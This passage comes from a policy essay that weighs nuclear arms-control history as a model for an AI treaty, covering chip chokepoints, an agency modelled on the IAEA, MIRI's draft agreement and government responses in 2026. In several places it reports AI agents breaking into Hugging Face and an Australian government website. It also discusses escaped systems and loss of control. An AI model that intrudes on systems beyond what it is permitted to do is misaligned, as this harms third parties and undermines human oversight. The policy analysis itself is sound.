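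The United States guaranteed the defense of allies in Europe and Asia if they went without nuclear weapons, and this protection reduced their need for a bomb. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. The historian Jonathan Hunt, whose archival work the essay cites, found that bargains within the alliances helped restrain regional powers, along with the public bargain in the treaty.

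The controls made a bomb slower, more expensive and riskier to build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did little of this by itself in its early years. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed outside it, and its inspectors checked only what governments chose to declare. Nuclear exporters tightened their rules after India's test in 1974. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led the IAEA to write a stricter inspection agreement, but it is voluntary and in force in only about 140 states.

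Pressure held back some of the governments that were not deterred by cost. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. According to the essay, sanctions have a mixed record in such hard cases but probably discouraged other states from trying.

Robichaud suggests that the norm may have mattered most. Dozens of countries that could have built a bomb decided not to, and joining the treaty and regional nuclear-free zones let them show their neighbours that they had made this decision. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also suggests that AI safety could learn from the nuclear taboo.

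Nobody can say precisely how much each influence contributed, because they strengthened each other and there is no alternative history to compare. A reasonable reading is that the treaty was necessary for much of the later system but could not have worked alone. That weakens, but doesn't defeat, the inference from nuclear history to an AI treaty. AI inspections would need other measures to support them, such as a reason for countries to feel safe without their own frontier models and a penalty for those that cheat.

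### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

A government can learn the physics of a bomb from published books, but getting the fuel is much harder because enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large, expensive plants. Inspectors concentrate on those plants. In the argument for controlling AI, compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, has the same role as the fuel. People can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but they have to manufacture, ship, house and power chips.

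The chips come through a remarkably narrow supply chain:

| Stage | Main supplier | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90 per cent |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, United States | Usually estimated at 80 to 90 per cent of sales in recent years |
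| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | Nearly all, between the three |

Supply is most concentrated in the lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns a few billionths of a metre across on silicon. Only one company sells them, and there is no equivalent. The figure for Nvidia is the least certain, because it depends on what counts as an AI chip and because Google and Amazon now design their own. TSMC manufactures most of those rival designs, so competition in design does little to reduce concentration in the rest of the supply chain.

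Nuclear fuel production is less concentrated than advanced chip production. Many countries mine uranium, and at least four large suppliers enrich it commercially. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran also built their own enrichment plants, whereas nobody has secretly built a factory for the most advanced chips.

The United States has already shown that the supply chain gives it leverage. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although it has since relaxed some of the rules, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines. China has responded by making AI chips with older equipment and trying to develop its own extreme ultraviolet machines. The chokepoints are real, but using them to hold a rival back gives the rival a strong motive to get around them. A future agency would need China's consent to monitor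 the factories China builds as a result.

Advocates of controlling chips admit that chips also differ from uranium. In a 2024 paper on computing power, Girish Sastry, Bengio and others noted that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, according to Hatz. They added that a trained model has no nuclear parallel, since its developer can release it and others can then run it without repeating the training. Controls on chips therefore have to work before or during training.

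The computation needed to train a model of a given capability also keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is set by physics and has hardly changed since the 1940s. A limit on computation that is strict today therefore becomes looser every year unless somebody lowers it.

Mauricio Baker studied how states verified nuclear agreements. According to Hatz, Baker concluded in 2023 that the difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments focused on hardware and developed the methods in advance. The second condition is demanding because somebody has to begin the work before there is a treaty to use it.

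### An agency on the model of the IAEA

The best-known proposal is for an AI equivalent of the IAEA. OpenAI's founders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, restrict how widely companies deployed them, and require audits. Companies could first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

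Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which disagrees with him. Other advocates want such an agency for AI to do research, set standards and spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries. There is no agreed draft, and "an IAEA for AI" can mean anything from a technical adviser to an inspectorate that can halt a training run.

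The real IAEA is closer to the modest end of that range. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists inspection and verification among the IAEA's core powers, but the agency cannot impose conditions that a state has not accepted. OpenAI's founders were therefore asking for a stronger body than the one they named.

An AI inspectorate would also need commitments to check. The IAEA's inspectors mostly check those that states made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state has yet promised to limit its frontier AI. The IAEA's history is encouraging, though, because the agency opened in 1957, eleven years before the treaty was signed. Its first, narrower task was to make sure that particular reactors and materials stayed in peaceful use, and it already had staff and methods when the treaty expanded its work.

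Asterisk similarly argues that weak early rules are no reason for despair, because governments can strengthen them after a warning. But the nuclear rules took about thirty years and several shocks to become strong, which is less reassuring for anyone who shares Bengio's fear that AI regulation will come too late.

### What RAND drew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In a 2025 study summarised by Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out conditions for an agreement and examined why the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in 1968 when the Baruch Plan had failed two decades earlier. They concluded that the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They found that the later treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping nuclear weapons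 from anyone else.

They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be and what they would gain from restraint. They also warn that rival countries will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

This is a serious difficulty for plans that start from the chip supply chain, which America and its allies mostly control. In "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, the participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs from states that refused to join. Another group of scholars has suggested an "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, subject to rules on its use, and would share the gains with the rest. Sharing is meant to serve part of the purpose that security guarantees served in the nuclear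 system, by giving countries a reason to forgo the technology. It might persuade a middling power, but it is harder to see why China, which already builds advanced AI, would accept exclusion or junior membership.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal avoids this problem by giving China the same powers as the United States. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published it for MIRI that November as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and the institute's May 2026 summary sets out its fifteen articles. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. The United States and China would sit on an executive council that acts only by unanimity, so each would have a veto. Other states would join later. A technical body under the council would do the monitoring.

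The draft limits training by counting arithmetic operations. A developer would have to report any run above 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros), hand over its code and data for supervised inspection, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and about thirty models had passed that level by 2025. The ban would therefore apply even to a training run a tenth the size of GPT-4's, although people could keep using existing AI that is safe.

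The limit on hardware is also low. States would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that many. If each chip performs some 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 16 of them would take about eighteen days to reach the amount of computation that must be reported and about five years to reach the amount that is banned. Somebody with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the ban only very slowly, unless a better training method cut the computation required.

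For that reason, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Its authors found a precedent for most of their rules, though not all of the precedents are nuclear:

| What states would have to do | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Gather large clusters in known places and open them to inspection | START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991 |
| Let monitors watch chip factories | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles; IAEA monitoring |
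| Let monitors check what the chips are doing | Shared missile-test data under START I; IAEA cameras and sensors |
| Control sensitive research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Accept inspections at short notice | The Chemical Weapons Convention |

MIRI answers several questions that Bengio left open in New York, including how members could respond to a state that broke the rules. They could impose sanctions, freeze assets, appeal to the Security Council and, as a last resort, carry out cyber or military attacks on a facility that was developing superintelligence. They could take these measures even against states that had never signed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such right, and no treaty authorized Israel's attacks on reactors. A member would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the others could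 use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

These terms go further than any nuclear agreement in force. They make sense if, as MIRI believes, catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent could reasonably find the research controls and the threat of force too drastic, but still want the inspections.

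MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft treaty all at once. It suggests that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by counting the chips in their own territory. They could then open a secure channel between officials, warn each other of major training runs and test verification methods together, before negotiating binding limits. The early steps resemble ordinary confidence-building between rivals, and they would be useful even if no treaty followed.

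### An argument from the American right

Some people with little fondness for the UN also support the nuclear comparison. Rob Maness is a retired US Air Force colonel who has run for the Senate in Louisiana as a Republican. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, published on the conservative website Townhall on 26 September 2026, Maness (2026) called for the United States to apply the lessons of nuclear weapons policy to AI and to keep people accountable for it.

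Maness (2025) had already raised the issue of accountability a year earlier, when he opposed giving AI any part in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. He asked how Congress or the public could hold leaders responsible for results that came from incomprehensible code. That article was about AI in the nuclear command system rather than limits on AI itself, but the concern about who is responsible for a machine's actions applies to both.

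Gibbons rejects much of the nuclear comparison but accepts it on a related point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Polls show that this worries most Americans, and it has led members of Congress to propose limits. The heads of a few AI companies, who unlike a president are not elected, likewise decide whether to release models that others could use to harm millions.

This reasoning may appeal to conservatives who would distrust a new international agency, because it starts from national security and personal responsibility. It does not necessarily lead to a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states rely on a version of nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to Hatz's account, if each power could disable the other's AI infrastructure, neither would dare to rush to build superintelligence. The plan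 does not require consent, but each government would still have to know what the other was training, and a mistaken alarm could lead to an attack.

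## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

Several critics of the nuclear comparison specialise in nuclear weapons. Gibbons, a political scientist who studies non-proliferation, examines three aspects she thinks others have neglected: command and control, safety, and the likening of AI development to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

She accepts the comparison on command and control as a warning against leaving an enormous decision to one person, but adds that the harm comes about differently. A president's order launches weapons that can kill multitudes within half an hour, whereas the damage from a released model comes later, as people use it maliciously. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, which protects against a reckless order. Requiring a second person to approve a model's release would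 help less, because nobody can foresee everything that users will do with it.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project affects policy more directly. In 2024 the commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who take the original project as a model will want to go faster, so the nuclear comparison can support a race as easily as a treaty. Gibbons distrusts the comparison Bengio used, but she wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is close to his own plea for time.

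The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison is too comforting. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) describes how people facing uncertainty turn to history and find a story that ends well, in which rivals managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, makes nearly the opposite complaint. It criticises the 2023 declaration, endorsed by Bengio, that placed AI alongside nuclear war, and warns that equating AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. It likens AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests far from any explosion.

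Neither complaint fits Bengio very well. He used the comparison to raise an alarm, and his example of a banking system that stops working is the sort of spreading disruption CISAC has in mind. Nuclear winter is also an awkward image to set against arms control, because Mikhail Gorbachev later said research on it had encouraged him to seek disarmament.

Hatz defends the comparison more generally, arguing that researchers use nuclear history to borrow concepts, learn from failures and make ambitious proposals thinkable, and that none of these uses requires AI to closely resemble a bomb. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it is less help to someone who wants a treaty, because a difference matters there if nuclear agreements worked because of a feature that AI lacks.

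### Many uses and large profits

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the nuclear framework is conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy. They prefer practical rules for each sector.

Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but inspectors can distinguish civilian fuel from weapons material by measurement. Fuel for a typical power station contains 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent. AI has no such physical marker. A model uses the same skill to find security flaws whether it is repairing them or exploiting them. One study in Hatz's review draws on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which defined the forbidden weapons by how far they could fly. It concludes that AI agreements will need technical features that let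 an outsider tell restricted systems from permitted ones.

A country that gives up frontier AI may also be giving up the most profitable part of the industry, whereas countries that gave up nuclear weapons could keep their reactors.

The best reply is that a treaty could apply only to frontier AI and leave hospitals and banks free to use what already exists. Sector rules also miss the risks that worry Bengio most, since rules on AI in medicine or finance would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

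This difference rules out a treaty that would abolish AI the way disarmament treaties try to abolish nuclear weapons. Narrower limits are still possible, but they would cost companies money, which will make them harder for those companies' governments to accept.

### Companies build it

In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), Tooze says he thinks the threat from AI is unprecedented in that it grew out of the private sector, from the technical and commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, by contrast, worked for a government that kept them in isolation.

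In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, defence analyst Iskander Rehman explains why this matters for arms control. Cold War negotiators had detailed knowledge of the arsenals they were discussing. If companies develop important military technology without their government's knowledge, its diplomats cannot bargain over that technology or promise that it complies with an agreement. Companies might also evade export controls, or refuse to share a key technology in a crisis.

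Treaties have covered private companies before. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), suggest making countries similarly responsible for their companies' AI activities. A government can also take more direct control. Rehman recalls that Abraham Lincoln nationalised the telegraph network during the American Civil War and that the US government took over the merchant marine in the Second World War.

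Private ownership therefore doesn't in itself prevent a treaty, but a government has to know what its companies are doing before it can promise anything on their behalf. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same is true of nuclear weapons. Christopher David LaRoche is a fellow in nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, and Ankit Panda hosts a podcast on nuclear dangers.

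Some history supports LaRoche and Panda's view that domestic rules should come before a treaty. The United States passed its Atomic Energy Act in 1946, twenty-two years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Domestic rules in the United States and China would also contain much of what an early AI treaty would require. But either government may refuse to restrain its companies until the other does the same. Starting at home therefore seems right for reporting and inspection, which cost little and could begin at once, but less convincing for strict limits on training, which probably need some assurance that the rival will also comply.

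### Anyone can copy a released model

Two writers in Foreign Affairs, whom Gibbons quotes, make what may be the most damaging objection to the nuclear analogy. They write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that people can use and improve.

Every warhead needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but a trained model is a file that thousands of people can copy within hours once its developer publishes it. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs, but no government could be sure it had deleted every copy of a published model. Developers also often publish their models. The Modern War Institute essay attributes much recent progress, including that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, to such open releases. The Trump administration supports the practice because it wants American AI to spread faster than Chinese AI.

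Nuclear secrets leaked too. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, infers that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind. Decades later, the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan gave Libya drawings of a warhead. Libya never built it, because the drawings were of little use without the fuel.

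That history is only partly reassuring, because a stolen or published model already contains the result of the expensive training run. In that respect it is more like stolen bomb fuel than a stolen bomb design. Whoever has the model still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

A treaty that relies on inspections after a dangerous model has been publicly released will fail, but rules that apply earlier can still work. This gives Bengio a good reason to want a safety check before training as well as before deployment. The rules would also have to cover theft, since a private model that is poorly guarded may be stolen and made public.

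### Progress without a test explosion

When the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters. Some senior officials in Washington did not believe it until they saw more evidence. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman argues that there will probably be no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Neither power may know that the other has achieved it, and people may take a long time to recognise that anybody has.

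He adds that AI's effects may come more slowly than the bomb's. Hiroshima showed everyone at once what the weapon could do, whereas general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, a point he takes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Slow adoption offers some reassurance about economic upheaval but very little about loss of control, because the agents that reached Hugging Face did not have to wait for businesses to adopt them.

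Agreement on AI controls is harder without an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, because experts still dispute how serious the danger is. But a disaster would not guarantee agreement. The United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN less than a year after Hiroshima, and the plan failed.

Nuclear treaties have also drawn lines across continuous scales. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, although a 151-kiloton test would have been hardly more dangerous. The IAEA's 20 per cent threshold for highly enriched uranium is also a convenient line, and the material does not change suddenly there. Nuclear tests were not always visible, either. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive test ban differed by a single number. The treaty they signed that year left out underground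 tests.

A treaty can still set a threshold even though AI grows gradually, provided that somebody can measure the quantity being limited. But a treaty whose obligations began only when superintelligence arrived would be seriously flawed, because the parties could argue indefinitely about whether it had arrived.

Garrison Moratto draws a more pessimistic conclusion from continuous progress. In *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (2026), he argues that any strategic "plateau" will come only from control "of the continuum", not from a balance of power. By the continuum he seems to mean AI's unbroken development, in which no position stays secure for long. The essay, distributed by RealClear Wire, also appeared on Watts Up With That? as *Infinite Friction* (2026), where the balance he rejects is a static one that governments negotiate, as in old nuclear doctrines.

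Nuclear weapons have sharply diminishing returns, whereas nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which further gains stop mattering. American planners calculated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76 per cent of Soviet industry and that 800 would destroy about 77 per cent. Once each side could do such damage after absorbing an attack, it had little to gain from more warheads and could safely discuss limits.

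Nuclear strategists often regarded rough equality between rivals as stabilising, but in AI it may have the opposite effect. In a model of technology races that Hatz describes, close competition is particularly dangerous. Spending on safety could even increase the risk in that model, by encouraging a competitor to deploy an immature system sooner.

Still, Moratto exaggerates how static the nuclear balance was. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and both powers then put several warheads on each missile. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a fixed limit would last without revision, but it does little to justify giving up on limits, because governments have more need to negotiate a stable balance if none will form by itself.

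### Deterrence needs an owner in control

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening people who can decide not to attack. An AI agent that has escaped its developer may not care what happens to the developer's country, and that country's government may be unable to stop it. The Modern War Institute essay says nuclear weapons pose no equivalent of the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making an AI system's goals and actions match what people want. Even the doomsday machine feared in the Cold War was a simple device without a will of its own. Nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while AI safety is also about controlling a system that might outwit them.

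This is the deepest difference, but arms control covers more than deterrence. Some of it began with the fear that a weapon might go off against its government's wishes. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Klyman and Piliero note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries also shared expertise on restricting access to their weapons, and propose that adversaries share AI safety technology.

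According to Hatz, Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China found that helping with more complex technologies required close technical contact and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing its secrets. Methods for controlling frontier AI are likely to be among the more complex technologies, because the same research can help a company build a more capable model.

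Deterrence therefore cannot be a remedy once a system has escaped human control. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the plan to deter rivals by threatening their AI infrastructure, partly avoids this problem because it threatens people before they finish building the system. The risk of losing control may even help a treaty, since no government benefits from a system that nobody can control. But governments may disagree about whether a given system could be controlled. The government most confident that it could keep control would be the most tempted to break a ban, even though it might be wrong.

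### The treaties themselves are in trouble

A separate objection is that nuclear arms control is failing, which would matter even if AI were exactly like nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that agreements which took decades to build have collapsed.

New START had weakened long before it expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired. No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals, and each government has to rely on its own intelligence to judge the other's forces.

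The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in better condition, but its members are struggling to agree. Their 2026 review conference ended without consensus, as did those of 2015 and 2022. It also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The treaty remains in force because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The IAEA, which carries out inspections under the treaty, can still alert the Security Council to problems. The Arms Control Association said in October that the agency had reported Iran to the council.

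The most damaged part of the system is restraint between the leading powers, which an AI treaty would need most. Non-proliferation has held up better, with no new nuclear power since North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

New START worked better than its end suggests, though. American and Russian inspectors carried out 328 inspections under it, and it broke down because relations between the two countries deteriorated, not because inspectors could not do their work. A treaty that fails after ten or fifteen years may still be worth having for the time it provides.

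However, the end of an AI treaty would be more dangerous than the end of a nuclear one. A government needs months or years to add large numbers of warheads after a nuclear treaty ends, but a company could start a forbidden training run almost immediately because the chips would still be in its data centres. Negotiators would need to plan for the end of an AI treaty from the start, for example by keeping monitors in place until a withdrawal took effect.

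### Aviation, medicines, germs and chemicals

Bengio's own programme borrows from medicine and aviation as well as nuclear energy. Many of the researchers Hatz reviews also reject copying a single institution and expect several overlapping ones to govern AI.

In aviation, a UN agency sets common standards, and national authorities certify aircraft and enforce the rules. A country can refuse entry to airlines whose home regulator is too lax, which gives other governments a reason to comply. An AI version would shut uncertified models out of large markets. It would also require independent investigations of accidents, so someone other than OpenAI would have had to explain the Hugging Face breach. Aviation is also a warning about Bengio's independent experts, because the American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed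 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Restricting market access also wouldn't help with a model that a company uses only internally.

Drug regulation is the closest precedent for making developers prove safety. A company tests a drug on a few volunteers, then on larger groups, and regulators can stop it at each stage. An equivalent system for AI would grant permission in steps and require more evidence for more capable models. A country could start without a treaty, which will please critics who put domestic rules first. But most of the risk in a drug trial falls on people who have agreed to participate, and the events of 2026 showed that an AI test can harm outsiders.

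Biological weapons resemble AI in some troubling ways. Germs can multiply, the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the equipment is fairly cheap. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the whole class of weapons, even for states that already had them. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. An AI treaty on this model would be quick to write and would establish a norm, but rivals would have little reason to believe that the others were complying. Klyman and Piliero also favour norms, such as compulsory risk assessments and limits on AI in influence operations. These would have the same weakness wherever cheating is easy and valuable.

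The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is probably a better guide for Bengio's ban than any nuclear treaty. It imposes the same prohibition on all its members and allows inspections of a large commercial industry. It handles dual use by banning toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes, with lists of the most dangerous substances to guide inspections. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, some 72,000 tonnes, though Syria had used chemical weapons even after joining. A similar AI treaty would combine a general ban with a technical list that experts could revise as models changed. Chemical companies could accept inspections because nerve gas was never an important part of their business, but the most capable models are the main business of the companies that an AI treaty would restrict.

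## How governments and AI companies responded

Governments and AI companies said a great deal about controlling AI in the autumn of 2026, but very little of it was a response to Bengio. AFP's report on his interview included two political statements, both made before the report was published. President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on Monday 14 September, the day before Bengio spoke to the agency, according to RTL Today. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made her remarks on Wednesday, earlier on the day the report appeared.

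The Security Council meeting of 23 September came closer to an exchange, because Bengio and three company heads briefed the Council in the same session in which member states spoke. But the delegates mostly disagreed about whether the world needs common rules for AI at all, rather than about licences, insurance or his other proposals. The only government decision that concerned him personally was Canada and Germany's funding of LawZero, which pays for his research but does not commit either country to a treaty.

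Bengio's call was part of a much wider debate about AI. Joris de Mooij of New York University notes in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier.

### The United States

On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly why he opposed international oversight of AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a ‘globalist scheme’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he said that the people who had warned about global warming were now warning that AI would kill everyone, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. Earlier that month he had written on Truth Social that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

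Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the American case to the Security Council the next day in more diplomatic terms. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure, and he offered allies a share in the benefits, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that he wanted each government to develop its own expertise and institutions, with cooperation focused on sharing best practice.

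Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had explained the economic reasoning in June at a Washington summit on technology partnerships. According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. In his view, a country's sovereignty depends on contributing to future breakthroughs, which it can do without owning every part of the supply chain. By that reasoning, a partner would gain more from access to American technology than from a vote on how Americans develop it.

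This is a reasonable argument about prosperity, but it doesn't address the danger Bengio describes. On the day the Council met, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Australia could acquire all the expertise Kratsios recommends and still have no say over how an American company trains and tests its agents, and shared best practice would help only if the company followed it.

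The US government's actions in 2026 also fit poorly with the word "hoax". A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and treats the result as licensing in practice.

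Roytburg adds that the administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation is a judgement about a supplier, so it is poor evidence that anyone was checking whether a model was safe. The restrictions on releases are better evidence that the administration accepts state control of frontier AI.

The Trump administration rejects sharing that control with other countries. Trump boasted in his Truth Social post that the government already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the AI companies. Bengio also wants a government to be able to refuse a model, but only after independent experts have examined the evidence. Officials in Washington have decided case by case, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The episode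 supports Bengio's argument by showing that a government can take a frontier model off the market. It also shows how licensing might concentrate power, which he counts among the three threats.

In Semafor's *View* (2026), the journalist Ashley Gold describes the White House and its allies as lonely in insisting that American AI must accelerate without governments setting ground rules. This fairly describes the speeches in New York. It describes policy less accurately, partly because of the restrictions on releases and partly because other powerful states were also reluctant to accept limits.

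### China and Russia

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, agreed with Bengio that AI needs international governance, but he was mainly concerned about who would be left out. He warned the Council against technology cliques that make other countries take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to ABC News. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, he argued that exclusive groups slow progress everywhere and harm the development of smaller countries. He said they also split technical standards, so that systems stop working together, and called this a hidden danger to global security.

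He proposed instead making the UN the main channel for governing AI, giving developing countries a larger voice there, and encouraging open models, which anybody can download and adapt. He also asked for stronger regulation, emergency response and international cooperation, and said humans must always have the final decision over military AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) accordingly describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

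In another Council debate on 24 November, Fu defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security to justify technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar right in exchange for renouncing nuclear weapons, but Fu did not name anything that China would give up in return.

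American export controls restrict China's supply of chips, so China gains if other governments come to see such barriers as illegitimate. It also benefits from open models, which win users abroad for Chinese companies. According to Chronicle.lu, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. China also has a veto in the Security Council.

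Fu may be sincere, but the measures he listed would place few demands on China. They would not require a Chinese company to stop a training run or admit a foreign inspector. His support for open models is compatible with Bengio's licensing only if models are independently checked before they are published.

The Council had invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting lists only Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue as guest speakers, so the Council apparently heard safety promises from American companies but not from their Chinese competitors.

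Russia's deputy ambassador took a position closer to Washington's. He said that states should decide on controls nationally, and that any dialogue must be between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua. Russia also has a veto, so the Council could impose binding rules on AI only if none of the three governments blocked them.

### France, Britain and the leaders' call

France had to explain why AI belonged before the Security Council, which deals with threats to international peace. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that could be used for peaceful or harmful ends. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged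 states to write common rules within the UN.

Barrot also came closer than any other minister at the meeting to Bengio's comparison. "Just as with the atom back then," he said, the international community must regulate AI to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst, ABC News reports. His comparison covers nuclear energy as well as weapons. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and guard nuclear material, which led to the creation of the IAEA. Barrot's pairing of potential with danger resembles that plan more than a treaty limiting warheads. It may also suit France, which has a large nuclear power industry and an AI company, Mistral, that still hopes to catch up with its American rivals.

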